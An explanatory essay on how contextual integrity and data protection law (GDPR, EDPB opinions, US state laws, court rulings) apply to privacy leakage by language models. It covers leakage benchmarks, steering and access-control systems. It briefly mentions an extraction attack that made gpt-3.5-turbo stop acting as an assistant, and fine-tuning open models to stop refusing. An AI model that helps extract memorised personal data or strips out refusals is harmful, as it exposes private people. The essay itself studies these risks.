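The models still often leaked private information. In one scenario, Alex has asked a colleague to keep an eating disorder private, and someone at lunch asks why Alex has been away. Llama 3.1 8B took the colleague's role in 200 such scenarios and disclosed private information in 42.5% of them. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios, so the rate may have been much higher in the half where it was inappropriate.

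Wang and colleagues then tried *steering*, which means changing the hidden states while the model writes its answer. For each of three parameters, they calculated a direction v, roughly the direction in which the hidden state moves as that parameter changes. They then added all three to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

The number α sets the strength of the change. The new leakage rate on the role-play scenarios is reported as both 5% and 0.5%, and the reported reduction of 98.8% matches the lower figure. The table shows the share of leaks on two existing benchmarks with α = 1.

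| Model | ConfAIde, before | ConfAIde, after | PrivaCI-Bench, before | PrivaCI-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24.1% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 38.5% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Mistral | 25.9% | 1.9% | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 | 23.7% | 43.3% | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Most of the models improved, but Llama 2 leaked far more on ConfAIde. The leakage scores of zero also need some caution, because steering can make answers worse in general, and a model could score zero by writing nonsense.

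With α = 0.5, steering by one parameter at a time raised Llama 3.1's leakage on ConfAIde from 24.1% to between 53% and 63%, while steering by all three together lowered it to 2.6%. This fits Nissenbaum's view that no single parameter determines whether sharing information is appropriate. But adding the sender and the subject, which her theory also requires, made steering less effective. The directions seem useful for controlling these models, but they don't seem to be a copy of her theory inside them.

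Developers can also train a model to behave differently. Earlier attempts rewarded an agent for including certain strings in a message and leaving out others, which has the same weakness as the PII test. Tamber and colleagues instead used their human annotations, 3,516 in total, which cover 1,350 pairs of messages and include written explanations. During training, a second model scored the agent's new messages after reading what people had said about two earlier messages for the same task. Small open models trained this way improved on the researchers' own test and on existing benchmarks, though they still inherit the annotators' disagreements.

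### Can a model follow a norm that nobody recorded?

All of these experiments, like the benchmarks, include the secret and the circumstances in the prompt. A model answering from memory usually has no record of where a detail came from, so it would often have to infer the norm from the detail itself.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, provide evidence that inferring a document's privacy norms is difficult even with the whole document available. They wrote a privacy policy for an invented clinic with 105 documents, then asked six models, in seven configurations, to label each document with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. The models got the sensitivity right for 78–86% of the documents. They reproduced the full list of permitted roles for 23–80%, and larger models were not consistently better.

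The contents of a psychiatric record are obviously sensitive, but they don't show whether this clinic lets nurses read it. The models may sometimes have chosen a reasonable policy that differed from the one in the study, which relied on a single annotator. Their decisions were also inconsistent. When Thornton and colleagues repeated the same request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions varied, depending on the configuration.

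A lab has several ways to supply the missing norm, each with a cost:

- It can train the model to follow defaults, such as never giving a private person's home address to a stranger. Defaults handle the clear cases, but they will be wrong for a maintainer who wants parcels sent there.
- It can add a line to each training document that states the kind of site and any known terms. Somebody has to write those lines, and the model may later recall the number without the line.
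- It can search the training data for a personal detail before the chatbot states it, and apply the norms of the pages it finds. This works for phone numbers but not for a reworded diagnosis.
- It can train the model to withhold personal details whenever it does not know the source. The person with an urgent bug report then has to look elsewhere.

Even a model that can identify the right norm cannot check who is asking. Refusing can also reveal information. If a chatbot answers most questions about Alice but says it can't discuss her divorce, it has confirmed the divorce. To avoid this, it would need to give the same reply about people who are happily married.

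Refusal also leaves the detail in the weights. Nasr and colleagues' attack on gpt-3.5-turbo worked by making the model stop behaving like an assistant. Anyone who downloads an open model can also train it to stop refusing.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

Thornton and colleagues conclude that a model shouldn't decide who may receive a document. In their system, an ordinary program stands between the chatbot and the clinic's files. An accountable person or body writes the policy. For each request, the program checks the user's role, setting and assigned patients against the document's label, and refuses anything the policy does not clearly allow. It ignores the wording of the request, so users can't get access by making up a convincing story.

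A doctor can therefore read the records of their own patients but not those of a colleague's patients. If the same doctor makes the request while doing administrative work, the program refuses, because the role of doctor carries no authority there. This is close to Nissenbaum's idea that the capacity in which people act determines what they may receive. In a test with 24 invented users and all 105 documents, the program followed its policy in all 2,520 possible cases, allowing 259 and refusing 2,261. A correctly written program should do this, and the test does not show whether the policy is a good one.

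Models are less dependable as judges. Thornton and colleagues also gave them 214 cases based on US court decisions about health privacy. The most accurate model agreed with the courts in 87.8% of cases, but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

The program controls which documents the model can read, but Thornton and colleagues exclude memorised text from its scope. If the clinic had fine-tuned the model on its records, the model could repeat a diagnosis without requesting any file. Access rules therefore work only if private details stay out of the training data, or at least the model has not memorised them. A clinic can do this by using a general model and keeping its records in a separate store. It can then correct or delete a record without retraining the model.

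The same arrangement could help the developer. The lab would filter phone numbers out of the training text and let the chatbot look up the project page when somebody asks how to report a bug. The filter could be crude, because a deleted number would still be on the page, along with the note about what it is for. But the lab has no equivalent of a clinic's staff records to check users against, so access rules can only allow what any stranger may see. A home address that the developer once posted by mistake would therefore have to stay out of the store.

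## How does data protection law treat reuse in a new context?

Whether the developer can legally make a lab keep a phone number out of its chatbot depends largely on where the developer lives. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers nearly everything an organisation can do with information about an identifiable person, even if that person posted it on a public web page. In the United States, several state privacy laws exempt such information because it is public.

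The GDPR regulates "processing", which includes collecting, storing and using data as well as passing it on. It therefore applies to training, which is hard to evaluate under contextual integrity because no data flows from one party to another. In effect, EU law already includes the use parameter that Datta wanted Nissenbaum to add.

### Is purpose limitation a transmission principle?

Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is a *controller*. It must collect the data for a specific, stated purpose and may not later process it in a way incompatible with that purpose, a rule called *purpose limitation*. If a controller wants to reuse data for a new purpose and has neither consent nor a law that allows it, it must consider the five factors listed in Article 6(4). The table compares these factors with Nissenbaum's theory, using the example of a code-hosting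 site that collected maintainers' phone numbers to secure their accounts and now wants to train a chatbot on them.

| Factor in the GDPR | Closest part of contextual integrity | The hosting site |
|---|---|---|
| Any link between the old purpose and the new one | Transmission principle | Securing an account has nothing to do with training a chatbot |
| The context of collection, especially the person's relationship with the controller | Source context and roles | Maintainers gave their numbers to a service they depend on |
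| The nature of the data | Information type | Private phone numbers |
| Possible consequences for the person | Interests, in the CI heuristic | Strangers may call |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonyms | Transmission principle, if it can include technical methods | The site could remove the numbers first |

The site would probably fail this test, and it would probably fail under Nissenbaum's theory for much the same reasons. The main difference is that the list doesn't include the recipient, who matters only by affecting the consequences.

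The resemblance is weaker for a lab that scrapes the developer's page. Lawyers usually read Article 6(4) as a rule for controllers that reuse data they already hold. The lab is a new controller that collects the page for its own purpose, such as training a language model. Purpose limitation holds the lab to that purpose, but not to the developer's purpose of letting people get in touch about the software. A transmission principle, by contrast, still applies after the information changes hands. The lab also chooses its purpose itself, which is what Nissenbaum objected to when policymakers let a business model define the context.

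The EU's national data protection authorities sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), they should expect a company to explain what type of model it is developing, what the model should be able to do, and whether it is for internal use or for sale. A purpose as vague as "improving our services" would not meet this requirement, but a company developing a general-purpose chatbot can meet it even if the chatbot will answer almost any question about anybody.

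### Legitimate interest and reasonable expectations

A controller also needs a legal basis for processing. Labs can't ask everyone whose name appears on the web for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". The EDPB divides the assessment into three steps. First, the lab must have a lawful interest that is real and precisely stated, and developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, and it isn't if a less intrusive method would work. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the lab's interest.

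The second step, the necessity test, could help the developer. If a lab can filter phone numbers out of its training text and let the chatbot look up the project page instead, training on the number seems unnecessary. But the test would not stop the lab from training on the rest of the page.

The third step comes closest to contextual integrity, because it depends on what people can reasonably expect when and where their data is collected. The EDPB's list of relevant circumstances includes the context and source of the data, the site's privacy settings, any relationship between the person and the company, and whether the person knows that the data is online. Public availability is only one of several circumstances on the list. The EDPB adds that people don't necessarily expect a practice just because a company's privacy policy mentions it, which is also Nissenbaum's objection to notice and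 choice.

A lab could pass this test and still break a norm. The contextual integrity heuristic gives the established norm a presumption in its favour, while the GDPR weighs the company's interest against the individual's without that presumption. The lab also assesses training once, for everybody. It can assess the chatbot's later use separately, but it would still be judging a type of service, not whether a particular stranger has a bug to report or a grudge.

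When a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, people can object for reasons arising from their own situation. The company then has to stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A developer who is being harassed could use this right, but only if they know that the lab has their data.

### Health details and the Cologne ruling

The teacher's post about her stay in hospital has stronger protection because it concerns her health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB holds that public access alone is not enough. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the person had explicitly chosen, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

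The teacher's case is uncertain under that test. She chose to post on a forum that anyone can read, but she may have thought of it as a conversation among members. The exception clearly would not cover someone else's post about her illness, because only she can make her own data manifestly public. That makes the test more protective than the argument that anything on the open web is free to use. But once the exception applies, it sets no condition on who receives the data, so it makes no distinction between the other patients and her headteacher.

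Read literally, the same judgment could make almost any large web crawl unlawful. The Court of Justice said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item can bring the whole collection under the prohibition on processing sensitive data.

On 23 May 2025, after a summary review, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adult users. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to three facts: search engines could already find the posts, users could object or make their posts private, and the training data would not include direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. It held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to details about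 third parties only once the person concerned asks for their removal.

The ruling is final because nobody can appeal a decision of this kind in urgent proceedings, but it does not bind a court that holds a full trial. It is weakest on third parties. If a user's public post mentions a sister's illness, the sister has to discover the post and its use in training before the law protects her. The ruling also offers little guidance on labs that scrape other websites, since they have no accounts through which to notify people.

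### Public information in US state laws

California's main privacy law doesn't count "publicly available" information as personal information. The exemption covers government records and anything a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. Virginia's law has a similar exemption. In both states, information can also qualify if the person shared it with someone else without restricting it to a specific audience.

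The developer's phone number almost certainly falls under these exemptions, and so does the tenant's court file once it is online. The teacher's post probably does too, because the forum doesn't require an account. An EU regulator would consider the context in which she posted, whereas in California or Virginia the lab only needs a reasonable belief that the post was lawfully public. These laws include something like a transmission principle only where they refer to a specific audience. That provision may not protect a forum that relies on its members' understanding instead of a password or a rule.

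Most labs also fall outside federal privacy law. As ICLE explains, each of the main federal privacy statutes regulates particular organisations or services, such as hospitals, credit bureaus, banks, video services and children's websites. A company that trains a general model on web text is usually none of these, even if the text includes medical details.

### Do weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, the GDPR applies to anyone who stores or distributes the model. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that weights do not contain personal data, because a model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, and these fragments are too small to contain information about an individual. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data. The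 authority still counts training on personal data and producing it in answers as processing, but argues that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

In December 2024, the EDPB concluded instead that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if only as mathematical relations. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the probability that someone could extract their data from the model and the probability that a query could produce it, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

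This standard is much stricter than the average rates that most leakage tests report. If a model reproduces only 0.2% of the phone numbers that testers try, the people whose numbers it reproduces are still not anonymous. The EDPB also points out that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. Whether a model meets the standard can also depend on who can query it. A model that only a company's own employees can query may need less protection against extraction than the same model on the open web.

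The EDPB's position is more convincing. A model that can produce all ten digits next to the developer's name has kept the information in some form, even though Hamburg is right that a single token or weight contains no information about the developer. A test based on what people can get out of a model also suits contextual integrity better than a general claim about how models store text. However, the test requires evidence about each model, and companies hold most of that evidence.

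Later decisions have not settled the matter. In July 2025, the French data protection authority, CNIL, adopted the same case-by-case approach as the EDPB and told developers to document their tests. In November 2025, two courts disagreed about similar questions in copyright law. The High Court in London held that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training images. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. Both were first-instance decisions, and neither concerned personal data.

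Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. But the exemption for public information still applies, so this would not help the developer.

### Erasing or correcting what a model says

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, including when someone has processed it unlawfully. A lab that still holds the developer's page in its training dataset can delete that copy fairly easily. On Hamburg's view, the developer can also demand that the chatbot stop giving out the number, but cannot demand any change to the model. On the EDPB's view, the request can extend to the model if the number can still be obtained from it.

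That right is hard to enforce, given the limits of retraining and unlearning. CNIL accepted in 2025 that cost or technical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing to change a model. It suggested filtering the model's outputs instead, though this leaves the number in the weights.

Unlawful training can also affect companies that use a model later. The EDPB says a company deploying someone else's model should appropriately check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully to build it. But if the model is anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its use. This gives labs a reason to prevent memorisation, but it also means a lab could scrape data unlawfully and still have a model that is lawful to use.

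Correction raises a different problem, because it often concerns details that the model invented. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has filed two such complaints. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025, noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number of children he had.

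The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so noyb can object to the invented murders even though that part of the answer did not come from information shared elsewhere. Contextual integrity applies only to the true details about the man's family, which became much more harmful next to the false ones.

Austria's authority passed the first complaint to Ireland in September 2024, and Ireland's regulator was still handling it in March 2025. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted only one fine up to March 2026, in the Italian case described below, so neither complaint had led to a fine by then.

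### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban in April after setting conditions. It fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision of 2 November 2024. Its charges included starting to train the models behind ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis, telling people too little about the processing, and failing to report a data breach.

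On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an EU establishment deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The judge held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, and decided only this one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal.

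The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court in June 2026. It also reports that the lawyers Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before February 2024. If neither country's regulator can act, nobody may ever rule on how OpenAI handled personal data when it launched ChatGPT. Christakis and Monga add that another company could deliberately avoid a ruling in the same way, by opening a European subsidiary while a case is pending. The judge could reply that a single regulator keeps the law consistent across the EU, but that does little for people whose complaints then go undecided.

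### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon write the legal basis for AI training into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, including an article that would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. National governments initially opposed the article, Agence Europe reported in April 2026 in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that similar wording was back in their draft by late May.

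EU governments agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. The right to object would apply whichever legal basis a company chose. Training data would be allowed to contain sensitive details only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete them. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

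noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and argues that the profits of AI companies would normally prevail over people's rights. KIberblick reads it differently and says that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, since this is part of relying on legitimate interests. On that reading, the article mostly confirms what labs already claim. But noyb is probably right that it would make training harder to challenge, because a judge could take it as a sign that legislators consider the interest strong enough in ordinary cases.

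Under the rule on sensitive data, if the teacher's post ended up in a model by accident, the company would have to stop the model from revealing it. This approach is closer to contextual integrity than a ban on every crawl that happens to contain a diagnosis, but it depends on the company finding the post.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to agree on one in February 2027, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the Parliament's political groups as still far apart in October. noyb lists Germany among the governments that supported the text, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. KIberblick gives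 the protection of trade secrets as one of Germany's main objections, so the German vote may have had little to do with AI training.

### Should the law target disclosure or scraping?

ICLE thinks liability should arise from harmful disclosure and misuse, regardless of what a model's weights contain. It also warns against counting details that a model makes up as leaks, since developers might respond by suppressing harmless answers.

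Contextual integrity also focuses on disclosure, but the US laws that ICLE describes would leave many harmful disclosures without a remedy. If a general chatbot tells the headteacher about the teacher's illness, its operator is not a hospital, so the federal health privacy law doesn't apply. The teacher could try suing for public disclosure of private facts, but courts generally require wide publicity, and the chatbot told one person. She would also have to find out about the conversation. A rule based on disclosure needs new duties to be effective, such as a duty to test for leaks before release.

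Amnesty International took the opposite view in May 2026, calling the mass scraping behind generative AI unlawful. If scraping is unlawful from the start, people don't have to wait for a leak or prove that one happened. Much in the GDPR supports this view. Scrapers seldom notify the people whose data they take, and the EDPB warns that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves.

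The EDPB asks regulators to assess each case of scraping, including any safeguards, and doesn't conclude that all scraping is unlawful. The Cologne court found Meta's training on public posts acceptable. A general ban would also prohibit much harmless learning. The case against scraping is strongest when a lab takes everything it can reach and doesn't try to exclude patients' forums or home addresses.

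### Lawful but wrong, unlawful but harmless

Suppose the teacher lives in Virginia and a people-search company there runs a chatbot trained on open forums. Her headteacher asks the chatbot whether she has ever been ill, and it describes her week in hospital. She posted the story herself on a page anyone could read, so the company can reasonably treat it as publicly available, and the state's privacy law does not protect it. The chatbot's answer still breaks the support group's norm of confidentiality.

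Now suppose the developer lives in Lyon, and a lab trains a model on the project page without first identifying a legal basis, as the Garante accused OpenAI of doing. A user who has found a security flaw asks the chatbot how to report it and receives the developer's email address. The lab has broken the GDPR, and a regulator could fine it. But the user sends the report to the developer, who put the address on the page for that purpose.
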